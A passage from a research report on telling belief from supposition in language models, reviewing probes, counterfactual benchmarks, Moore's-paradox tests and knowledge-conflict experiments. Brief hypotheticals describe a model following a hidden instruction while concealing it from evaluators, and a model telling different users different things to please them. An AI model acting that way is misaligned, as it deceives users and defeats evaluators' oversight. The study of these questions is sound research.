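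Bratman's notion of acceptance is a problem here too, since the defence lawyer acts on an alibi she doesn't believe. Friedman and Duede suggest varying the practical stakes, because acceptance depends on them while belief should depend on evidence. The researcher could run the booking once with free cancellation and once where a wrong ticket would make the diplomat miss the appointment. If the model books Sydney only when cancellation is free, it probably didn't believe the claim.

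Varying the task is a better test of belief than asking the model why it chose a flight. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options described by graded attributes, and compared the attribute each model named as most important with the one its choices showed to be most important. To test a supposed claim p in a similar way, a researcher could change whether p bears on the choice and see whether the choice changes.

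The evidence test examines why a model gives up a claim. The mathematician who supposes that √2 is a fraction keeps supposing it despite excellent evidence that it isn't. If a user asks a model to suppose that Sydney is Australia's capital, pasting in a government web page about Canberra shouldn't normally interrupt the exercise, but "never mind, forget that" should end it. If the model instead believed the claim because of a news report, the web page should count against it, but "never mind" alone should not.

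Requests and evidence both reach the model as text, and a single sentence can be both. "Suppose Sydney is the capital" is a request, but it may also be weak evidence that Sydney isn't the capital, because people seldom ask each other to suppose what they both already know. "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" is some evidence that it is. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) paired factual questions with various wordings a user might use to express a belief, and tested 16 models of up to 30 billion parameters. Some wordings persuaded the models more consistently than others. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, tended to go along with the context less. A researcher who compares one request with one piece of evidence may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording, so it would be better to use many versions of each.

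The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state of mind isn't a belief if you can't change it in response to strong evidence. This seems to be a reason against counting a model's learned knowledge as belief, because conversations don't change the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust within a conversation, and that people also often forget what they have learned. They suggest that a model could have beliefs in its current activations even if what its weights store doesn't qualify. If so, a researcher can't tell a belief from a supposition by whether it is in the weights or the activations. A belief picked up from a news report in the prompt would be in the activations, just as a supposition is, and would be gone by the next conversation.

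The "p, and I do not believe p" test comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. In one, the researcher asks the model to suppose that Sydney is Australia's capital and that the model doesn't believe it, then asks what it would write in a quiz. A good answer is "Canberra, and I'd get it wrong". But this only shows that the model can suppose things, since someone who really believed Sydney was the capital could give the same answer about the imagined case.

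The more useful version is to ask the model, in the middle of an ordinary supposition, whether it believes the claim it is reasoning from. A supposer can say no without any conflict, whereas someone who sincerely claims that p should say yes. Thomason's sentences about the cheating partner depend on the same difference. The main risk is that developers may have trained the model to deny having any beliefs, in which case a "no" wouldn't show that it is only supposing. Asking whether it believes that ice is frozen water would show whether that has happened. The next section describes an experiment that tried the paradox on language models.

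### How much should a belief survive?

A belief should hold up in varied conditions but still give way to good evidence. *The Stability Theory of Belief* (Leitgeb, 2014) offers a precise compromise, in which a belief's probability must be high and stay high as other information comes in. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) defines this stability relative to a chosen threshold of at least 0.5. A claim is stable if its probability stays above the threshold when you condition on anything that has a non-zero probability and doesn't rule the claim out.

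Suppose Ines and Tom are each waiting for a parcel. Each parcel may be with a neighbour, at the depot or stolen, and it is safe in the first two cases.

| Where the parcel is | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| With the neighbour | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| At the depot | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stolen | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Safe (neighbour or depot) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe, given that the neighbour doesn't have it | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33 |

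Both are 80% confident that their parcel is safe. When they learn that the neighbour doesn't have it, Ines stays above the threshold of 0.5 and Tom drops below it. "It's safe" is therefore stable for Ines but not for Tom. At this threshold, a claim is stable exactly when each possibility in which it's true is more probable than all the possibilities in which it's false combined. For Ines, the depot (0.3) is more probable than theft (0.2), but for Tom it isn't.

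Tom can still believe that his parcel is safe. Under the rule that Mierzewski takes from Leitgeb, people believe their strongest stable claim and everything that follows from it. For Tom, "the neighbour has it" is stable, at 0.7 against 0.3, so he believes it, and he also believes that the parcel is safe, because that follows. When the neighbour turns out not to have it, he rightly loses both beliefs. So when a model abandons a claim under some condition, a researcher should check whether that condition removed the model's reason for believing it. If it did, the model may have believed the claim all along.

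If a belief were anything above a fixed probability, your beliefs could contradict each other. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so you would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. Requiring stability prevents this. If you learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, the probability that ticket 1 loses falls to exactly 0.5, which isn't above the threshold. But this also means you don't count as believing that your own ticket will lose, which some people will find hard to accept.

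Stability also deals with the worry about Preservation from the previous section. If what you believe is stable, information compatible with it can't push its probability below the threshold, so you keep your old beliefs. But Mierzewski shows that if you apply Leitgeb's rule again after conditioning, your beliefs won't always change as the other AGM rules require. Ines already believes that her parcel is safe. If someone confirms it, her probability that the neighbour has it rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and that claim becomes stable. She has gained a belief by learning something she already believed, which AGM doesn't allow.

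*A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a set of slides, describes stable claims as having high probability "under salient suppositions". The theory is therefore closely related to the Ramsey test. To find out whether you believe p, you suppose various other things compatible with p and see whether you still accept p.

A supposed claim is stable inside its own scope. Someone may give "Sydney is the capital" a probability of one in a million, but once she supposes it, its probability is 1 and stays at 1 whatever compatible information she adds. If a researcher leaves "suppose Sydney is the capital" at the top of the prompt and then tries a quiz, a travel plan and a translation exercise, the answer will be stable without being a belief. To test for belief, she has to include some conditions that cancel the supposition. The same requirement applies to the graded measure of stability discussed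 later with truth probes, and to belief depth, which researchers use for claims they have trained into a model.

### Four standards that a supposition can also meet

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, so they propose looking inside it for a representation of truth. They set four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

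Accuracy requires that what researchers read from the representation, for example with a probe, is mostly correct on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well. But accuracy isn't enough by itself. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested an existing kind of probe that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%. The probe had picked up something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

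Coherence requires beliefs to fit together logically, or to obey the rules of probability, and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. Uniformity requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.

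The remaining standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. In the two philosophers' illustration, a researcher pushes the internal activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model switches its answer from an umbrella to a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

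A supposition can meet most of these sensible requirements while it is in force. It easily meets use, because we suppose things in order to reason from them. It can meet coherence if the supposer adjusts her other opinions properly. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that "true at world w" satisfies coherence as well as "true" does, and a consistent supposition describes such a world. It can also meet uniformity, because a model might mark claims as true for present purposes in the same way whatever the subject or reason. A probe would then give the same result for a supposed fact about cities or numbers as for a believed one.

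A probe's accuracy can't show whether the model believes or merely supposes a particular falsehood, such as "Sydney is the capital". Researchers measure accuracy over a whole set of statements, so if a supposition changes the probe's reading for one false statement in a hundred, accuracy falls by only one percentage point. A false belief would lower it by the same amount. If the supposed claim is true, accuracy doesn't fall at all. Accuracy can still help to show that a probe has found something related to truth.

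The four standards include no requirement about how beliefs change over time. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding one, and mention Leitgeb's idea that some beliefs should stay in place as new information arrives, but they decide to wait for better methods of measuring how a model's beliefs develop. The omission matters for separating belief from supposition because the two differ most clearly when the supposition ends.

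In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used linear probes to test models against the four standards. The probes read the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer adds to, and individual attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy. The models' behaviour changed reliably when the researchers pushed activations along the directions the probes had found, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires. The results from individual attention heads were especially encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have propositional attitudes such as belief on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

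This is good evidence that the models contain something that tracks truth and influences their output. But it could mark either what the model believes or what is true for the purposes of the text so far. Both kinds of marker would give the same readings on plain factual statements, and both would respond alike to the steering experiment, because changing a supposition should change behaviour too. To tell them apart, a researcher would need a statement that the model ordinarily treats as false. She would read the probe before the model is asked to suppose the statement is true, during the supposition, and after it is dropped. A belief marker should read "false" throughout, while a marker of what is true in the text should change to "true" during the supposition and return to "false" afterwards.

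### Behaviour, inner states and the attitude itself

Some philosophers would call the search for an inner marker unnecessary. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, behaving as the table predicts for belief is a large part of believing p, and a probe could at most help predict that behaviour.

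Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour. They sketch two replies. The first is that every conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. If so, asking about the capital in 20 conversations means questioning 20 agents, and a researcher who wants to know whether one of them holds on to a claim would have to vary the conditions within a single conversation. The second is that one model with a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, may be telling different users different things. If so, an answer that changes with the prompt could be a lie or a supposition, and researchers would need evidence other than the model's answers to tell which.

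Herrmann and Levinstein think it is easier to look for belief inside a model than in its behaviour, because researchers have complete access to its internals and rather little behaviour to go on. Friedman and Duede disagree. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they argue that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own, because researchers have to see what birds do before they can work out what feathers are for. More specifically, they object that mere acceptance could satisfy all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, and that present probes are too coarse to rule it out. They would start with behaviour, varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompt and tools, and how much of the earlier conversation remains in its context.

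Their objection works against a probe that researchers use only once, in one kind of context. It seems weaker against a probe that researchers read in each of the varied contexts, alongside the behaviour, and Friedman and Duede do leave room for mechanistic tools. Behavioural evidence also has limits. A model with a hidden instruction to act in every situation as though Sydney were the capital, and never to mention the instruction, could look just like one that believed it. Deleting the instruction would expose the pretence, but an outside evaluator might not know the instruction was there. An internal sign that the model still took Canberra to be the capital would then be very useful.

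Ideally, researchers could identify a model's attitude to a claim as well as the claim itself. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's attitudes over time, such as what it judges to be the case, how confident it is and what it wants. He names supposing as one attitude, and stresses that it matters a great deal whether a system believes a proposition, wants it to be true or merely supposes it. In the running example, a good log would contain the judgement that Canberra is the capital, the supposition that Sydney is, and the conditional that follows. Chalmers uses "attitude" loosely enough that a system could have one without having a mind.

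No such log exists, and Chalmers doesn't expect one soon. He notes that probing works for belief-like attitudes but doesn't obviously extend to others, because researchers need independent information about which attitude is present before they can train a probe to detect it. Thousands of prompts that begin with "suppose" wouldn't provide that information, because a model asked to suppose a claim might instead believe it, or repeat it without reasoning from it. To label the examples correctly, researchers would first have to run tests like those in the table.

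## Experiments that ask models to suppose something

Researchers have asked language models thousands of "what if" questions, mostly to test how well the models reason. A wrong answer may mean that the model reasoned badly from the premise, let a real-world fact override the premise, or lacked facts that the answer depends on. We would learn more about what a model believes from its answers after the hypothetical ends, but researchers have hardly studied those.

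### Reasoning from an "if"

In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang tested 29 models on short arguments containing "if", "must" and "might". For instance, a model had to say whether "Alex didn't finish the race" follows from "If Alex finished, Chris finished" and "Chris didn't finish". To check whether models were relying on what they knew about the world, the researchers also wrote versions with made-up words such as "flugel" and "blimmed". Models gave similar answers to both versions. On arguments whose validity nobody disputes, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5% right, while the weakest did no better than guessing. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but some of their mistakes are still instructive.

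The models mostly answered correctly that "If the match is struck, it will light" doesn't imply that the match will light if someone soaks it in water and then strikes it. The Ramsey test explains why this inference fails. When you suppose only that someone strikes the match, you still assume that it's dry, but you can't assume that once you also suppose that it's soaking wet.

The models did worse with a conditional inside another conditional, in a kind of example that goes back to the philosopher Vann McGee. In one example of this kind, three basketball teams are left in a tournament, and the Lakers have a 70% chance of winning it, the Warriors 25% and the Celtics 5%. It's certain that if the Warriors lose, then the Celtics will win if the Lakers lose too. The Warriors will probably lose, with a 75% chance. But if the Lakers lose, the Celtics' chance of winning is only 0.05 / 0.30, or about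 17%, because the Warriors are the likelier winners. So it doesn't follow that the Celtics will probably win if the Lakers lose, though it may seem to.

The argument fails because supposing that the Warriors lose rules out their winning, whereas thinking a loss likely still leaves them a 25% chance of winning. The models that did best on the other arguments all accepted this one when they had to answer immediately. They improved a lot when they could reason step by step first, but most still accepted it surprisingly often. In effect, they treated something they had only been told was likely as if they were supposing it.

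GPT-4 models also gave contradictory answers. When told that either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden, and that it's "not the case" that he must be in the garden, they answered that he is inside. They answered that this conclusion doesn't follow if he "might not" be in the garden, but also that "might not" implies "not must". When Holliday and colleagues put all three questions to leading models in one conversation, the answers were still often inconsistent and depended on the order of the questions. Some disagreements may come from poor logic, which is a problem for any test that credits a model with a belief when its answers agree.

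### Premises that contradict the facts

*IfQA* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) contains over 3,800 questions, most of which ask a model to suppose something that conflicts with what it has learned. One asks which mountain would be the world's highest if Mount Everest lost 300 metres. To answer it, a model has to know that Everest is 8,848 metres high and K2 is 8,611, and work out that Everest would drop to 8,548 metres, below K2. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exactly the expected answer to about 27% of the questions when it reasoned step by step from memory. That rose to about 46% when a search system supplied passages from Wikipedia, so a good part of its difficulty was a lack of facts.

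It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. The video game Elmo's ABCs came out in North America in 1999 and in Europe in 2001, and one question asks when it would have come out in Europe if the two releases had been simultaneous. GPT-3, working from memory, misdated the American release to 2000 and answered "2000", which is a correct inference from a wrong belief. Another system, which had looked up Wikipedia passages, answered "2001". The expected answer is 1999, so Yu and colleagues attributed this to poor counterfactual reasoning. But 2001 would be right if the American release had been delayed to match the European one. As with Bizet and Verdi, the premise doesn't settle which fact has to change.

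Later work found clearer cases of models relying on real-world knowledge when a premise contradicted it. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, used questions that require a model to combine a premise in the prompt with something it has learned. For example, a model asked which river the Eiffel Tower would stand near if it were in Rome has to take the location from the prompt and the river from memory. A model that answers "the Seine" has ignored the premise. Models generally struggled with these questions and often used only their learned knowledge. Simple further training didn't reliably fix this, and it often damaged what the models already knew.

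*Better Think Thrice (2026)* attributes such failures to training on factual data, which teaches a model what follows in the actual world but not in altered ones. That can't be the whole explanation, since models also learn from novels, thought experiments and proofs by contradiction. The paper usefully separates two tasks, recognising that the question now concerns an altered world and working out what happens there. A model that answers "the Seine" may have failed at the first, while one that answers "the Danube" has probably failed at the second.

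When reasoning from a supposition, relying on real-world knowledge is a mistake only if that knowledge replaces the premise or something the premise requires. Someone who supposes that Sydney is Australia's capital, for example, can still assume that parliament is in Canberra.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six leading models 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions had no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, marked the responses. Half of each score depended on whether the response supported the causal links it described, and half on whether it met requirements written for that question, including staying faithful to the premise. The marks agreed fairly well with human judgements, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62 out of 100,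 followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11.

Among responses that scored below 60, "premise drift", meaning a departure from the premise, affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the other models'. An answer to the smartphone question would drift if it had everybody ordering taxis through an app. Missing or unsupported causal steps were much more common, affecting 49% to 70% of these low-scoring responses. Drift is probably rarer among the responses that scored well. So by 2026, leading models usually stayed within the hypothetical, but had more trouble explaining what would happen in it.

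Holliday and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues didn't ask models about the real world after having them suppose something, so their results can't show whether a premise carries over into later answers. A model that believed each premise while answering the question could have scored just as well as one that only supposed it.

### Moore's paradox

Philosophers call the oddity of asserting "It's raining, but I don't believe it" Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on such sentences. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

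Zheng and colleagues gave each of 200 everyday propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", three endings: Moore's "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay", and the contradictory "but it isn't". They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked whether it made sense. Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, with the harmless one most acceptable, the contradiction least acceptable and Moore's in between. The exception was Claude Haiku when it reasoned before answering. No family of models found Moore's sentence more acceptable when it was reworded or had other text put between its halves, so the models had probably not just memorised a particular wording as unacceptable.

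Next, they kept the same words but moved the scene to a classroom, where a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to it. As a check, they also had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models accepted each sentence when the scene moved to the classroom.

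| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Harmless sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence, first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting made all three sentences more acceptable to models that answered immediately, but this accounts for well under half of the 40-point rise. When the models reasoned before answering, it accounts for very little of the 53-point rise. Most of the models evidently distinguished reading a sentence from asserting it.

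The models could have done so in more than one way. Someone who understands assertion might ask herself when she would say such a thing, and infer that Robin is probably in one of those situations. To test whether the models worked like this, Zheng and colleagues wrote 12 situations that varied the facts, Robin's evidence, Robin's beliefs and what Robin was doing. In one, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes Robin believe the opposite. Similarly, a visitor to a glass skywalk might know that engineers have passed it as safe and still expect it to give way.

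As speakers, the models first rated how likely Robin was in each situation to say that the claim was true, that it was false, or that Robin didn't know, or to say Moore's sentence. Then, as listeners, they read what Robin had said and rated how likely each situation was.

As speakers, most models followed the rule that you should assert only what you believe. They predicted that the frightened visitor would say that the skywalk isn't safe, and wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe it". But as listeners, the same models treated that sentence as a sign that Robin might well be in the visitor's position. With reasoning, models as listeners accepted as possible between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%. Only three models, from the Qwen and K2 families, had no mismatch in at least one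 mode.

The mismatch may not be a serious fault, since a listener who learns that Robin did say something strange has to explain it, and might reasonably settle on a situation in which the remark was merely unlikely. But the models could have chosen better explanations, such as Robin reading aloud or teasing a friend. It's also odd that reasoning made the mismatch more common.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they applied a rule instead. When Moore's sentence came without any context, 70% of the reasoning traces started from a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and concluded that the sentence makes no sense. Across all settings, 47% of traces mentioned Moore's paradox by name. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what Robin could assert. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku invoked the rule in every trace, and in about half of them it rejected a remark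 that was reasonable in the situation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the other results.

So the models can apply a rule that connects assertion with belief, and they can usually tell when someone isn't asserting. They could do this without having beliefs that their own assertions express, just as a tourist who has learned from a guidebook that a deeper bow shows more respect can judge other people's bows correctly without respecting anybody. The results don't show that the models lack beliefs either, since many people who have beliefs couldn't explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. All the questions were about Robin, even when the model played the speaker. Zheng and colleagues also compared asserting Moore's sentence with reading it aloud, not with supposing it, so they never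 asked a model whether it believed a claim while it was supposing that claim.

### Beliefs that belong to the user

That question might run into a problem already seen with questions about users' beliefs. If a user types, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?", the right answer is yes. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions that includes some of this form. On these, GPT-4o got 98.2% right when the user's belief was true but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

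A Nature Asia press release (2025) reports that newer models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that...", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. They evidently had some grasp of what a false belief is, so their trouble with the user's own false beliefs is puzzling.

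Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, attribute much of the accuracy gap between true and false claims to wording and to fact-checking. They tested ten open-weight models on KaBLE's statements, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy averaged 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The gap also varied widely between models. With "I believe", it was 7 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B.

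In about 43% of the responses that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right only 25% of the time, against 76% for the rest. When they added a line telling the models that their job wasn't fact-checking, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". A line that required fact-checking lowered it to 37%. They conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking, so that when asked whether the user thinks Sydney is the capital, they answer whether Sydney is the capital.

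This seems broadly right, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. The correct answer was always "yes", so an instruction that made the models more agreeable would have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim varied the position of the "yes" option, but this only made sure that models weren't just picking the first one. The study also included no closed models, and each test was a single exchange.

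KaBLE measures how well a model keeps track of what the user believes, and a model could do this well or badly whatever its own beliefs are. A model that replies "No, the capital is Canberra" when asked whether the user believes the capital is Sydney is holding so firmly to its own answer that it fails to say what the user believes. The tests worded with "I suppose" don't test supposition in this report's sense, because someone who says "I suppose Sydney is the capital" is usually expressing a hesitant belief.

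The confusion could still affect tests of a model's own beliefs. It would usually do no harm, since a model can sensibly answer "Do you believe that Sydney is the capital?" by considering whether Sydney is the capital. But during a supposition, "Is Sydney the capital?" can have one answer within the exercise and another in the real world. A model that treats the two questions as the same might then say that it believes something it is only supposing.

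### Suppose, infer, withdraw and ask again

Ending the supposition before asking would be safer, but models don't always handle withdrawn premises well. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models a simple selection task. The model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, who has the highest score.

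The models made the first choice correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should have changed, but in only 46.7% of cases like this one, where it should have stayed the same. Brief reasoning raised that 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped less. The models seem to have treated the withdrawal as a sign that their previous answer was wrong.

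A model that goes back to "Canberra" when a supposition ends might be responding to the same hint. In the Sydney example, the discharge test therefore also needs a question whose answer should stay the same throughout. The researcher can ask whether the capital is south of Brisbane, since both Sydney and Canberra are, though only Sydney is on the coast. She would first ask the questions below with no supposition in force. In a new conversation, she would ask the model to suppose that Sydney is the capital and work out whether the capital is on the coast. She would then withdraw the supposition and ask all the questions again. A model that only supposed the claim should answer as follows.

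| Question | Before | While supposing | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Australia's capital? | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Is the capital on the coast? | No | Yes | No |
| Is the capital south of Brisbane? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If Sydney were the capital, would the capital be on the coast? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the model still says the capital is on the coast after the user withdraws the premise, the premise is still affecting its answers, even if it correctly names Canberra. If it now denies that the capital is south of Brisbane, it is probably changing its answers because the user withdrew something, so its return to "Canberra" is weak evidence of what it believes. If it rejects the conditional in the last row, it has rejected a sound inference along with the supposition.

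To stop one answer from influencing the next, the researcher should copy the conversation after the withdrawal and ask each question in a separate copy. If she can, she should also record the probability that the model gives to "Canberra". If it falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.80 at the end, the exercise has made the model less confident, even if it still answers "Canberra". She would need to repeat the experiment with many other claims and several ways of withdrawing them.

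Comparing supposition with belief requires a second set of conversations, in which the user pastes in a credible news report that the capital has moved to Sydney, asks whether the capital is on the coast, and then says "never mind that". As in the evidence test, a model that believed the report should still answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital. If it goes back to "Canberra" as readily as it did after the supposition, either it never believed the report or it drops beliefs on request, and the experiment can't distinguish belief from supposition in that model.

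No published study appears to have run this experiment. Park and colleagues come closest, but their models had not already learned which candidate had priority, so they had no earlier belief to return to when the user withdrew the supposition.

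## Experiments in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A user who types "suppose" signals that the next claim needn't be true. In another large group of experiments, researchers leave that word out, state something false in the prompt and see whether the model answers as if it were true. Models often do, but this could happen for several reasons.

### One answer, four explanations

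Researchers call a contradiction between the prompt and what the model learned a knowledge conflict. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for the experimental design. A researcher asks "What is the capital of France?" and keeps the question only if the model answers "Paris", since the prompt can't contradict knowledge the model doesn't have. She then puts "The capital of France is London" before the same question. If the model now answers "London", it has followed the prompt, and if it still answers "Paris", it has relied on what it learned. She repeats this with many other facts and counts how often the model does each.

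A model could answer "London" for at least four reasons. It may have changed its belief. It may be supposing that London is the capital for as long as the conversation seems to require it. It may be relying on the source, as a call-centre worker reads the refund policy off a screen without forming her own view. Or it may be obeying, giving whatever answer the person who wrote the prompt seems to want. The answer is the same in each case, but different things should make the model go back to "Paris".

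| Why the model answers "London" | What should bring back "Paris" |
|---|---|
| It has changed its belief | Good evidence that the capital is Paris |
| It is supposing that the claim is true | The end of the exercise |
| It is relying on the source | A reason to distrust the source |
| It is obeying | A different instruction |

These explanations overlap. People who trust an encyclopedia usually come to believe what they read in it, and a model that obeys the instruction "treat this document as true" is doing something very close to supposing. Still, a researcher can test an explanation by changing something that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct.

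### Encyclopedias, Reddit posts and a bad memory

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) changed several such things. Their wider aim was to test a proposed indicator of consciousness in AI, though they don't claim that any model is conscious. The results were similar for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

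While the models reasoned in writing before answering, the researchers tracked how strongly each rival answer was present inside them. They copied an internal activation from a model's reasoning, pasted it into a separate run of the same model in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. If the continuation mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that activation. They repeated this for activations throughout the reasoning and subtracted the share that contained the false answer from the share that contained the true one. A positive score means the true answer was more prominent, and a negative score means the false one was. The table gives median scores for 300 questions, with the wording of the France example.

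| What came before the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory for facts is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| "The capital of France is New York", with an instruction to trust its own knowledge over the user's | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The same claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same claim on its own | −0.35 | 0.21 |
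| The same claim, credited to Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same claim, with an instruction to treat the user's input as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The control prompt "New York is a city" mentions the rival answer without asserting it, and it lowered the score a little. Asserting the claim lowered the score by a further 0.69 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama, so the models weren't just repeating a name from the prompt. This control doesn't rule out any of the four explanations, since they all assume that the model has taken in the claim.

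Crediting the claim to Britannica instead of Reddit lowered the score by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. This counts against pure supposition and pure obedience, because the source should not matter to a model that is only going along with a claim. But the score fell by 0.74 in Gemma and 0.29 in Llama between "New York is a city" and the Britannica version, and the switch from Reddit to Britannica accounts for only about a quarter of that in both models. The claim with no source lowered the score almost as much as the Britannica version. Obedience could also explain some of the difference between Reddit and Britannica, since a user who brings up an anonymous Reddit post may be hinting that she doubts it.

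The two instructions made a larger difference than the source did (0.48 in Gemma and 0.14 in Llama), although neither instruction contained any evidence about France. If beliefs depend on evidence, then a change of belief can't be the whole explanation. Supposition and obedience both predict this result. The models may also have relied on the source, because they might have taken "treat the user's input as authoritative" as information about how reliable the user is.

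The warning about the model's memory included no rival claim, so the model had nothing to suppose, no source to rely on and no suggested answer to repeat. If the warning made the model less sure of "Paris", a change in belief would be the natural explanation. However, the score fell by only 0.03 in Gemma and 0.05 in Llama, and it may have fallen because the model reasoned partly about its poor memory instead of about Paris.

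The score does reflect something about how the models reached their answers. It predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for a count of how often each candidate appeared in the written reasoning. The researchers also added activations carrying the answer that the model hadn't chosen. At a strength that left most responses coherent, this changed the final answer in 28% of cases, compared with about 5% when they added random noise to Llama. When they forced the model to repeat its earlier reasoning word for word, the answer still changed in 19% of cases.

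But an answer can be prominent without the model believing it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, "not necessarily what the model holds to be true". In 64% of the cases where a model resisted the false claim and answered correctly, the false answer had been prominent while it reasoned. It seems unlikely that the model believed the false answer in all of those cases and then rejected it. A supposition would probably be about as prominent as a belief, since a mathematician who supposes that √2 is a fraction has to keep that fraction in mind throughout her proof.

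A smaller result looks more like supposition. When the models gave the false answer, the true one had usually almost vanished from their activations. But when Llama was prompted to treat the user as authoritative, more of the true answer remained in its activations when it gave the false one. This might well happen when a model goes along with a claim without believing it, but it might also happen when a model is less sure.

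### "Suppose" counts as persuasion

The wording of a false claim also affects how often models go along with it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* covers 19 wordings of each of 3,462 false claims, almost 66,000 statements in total. After a statement such as "The capital of France is London", the researchers asked separately whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. They counted a model as following the context only if it answered "no" about Paris and "yes" about London, so that a general tendency to answer "no" wouldn't distort the result.

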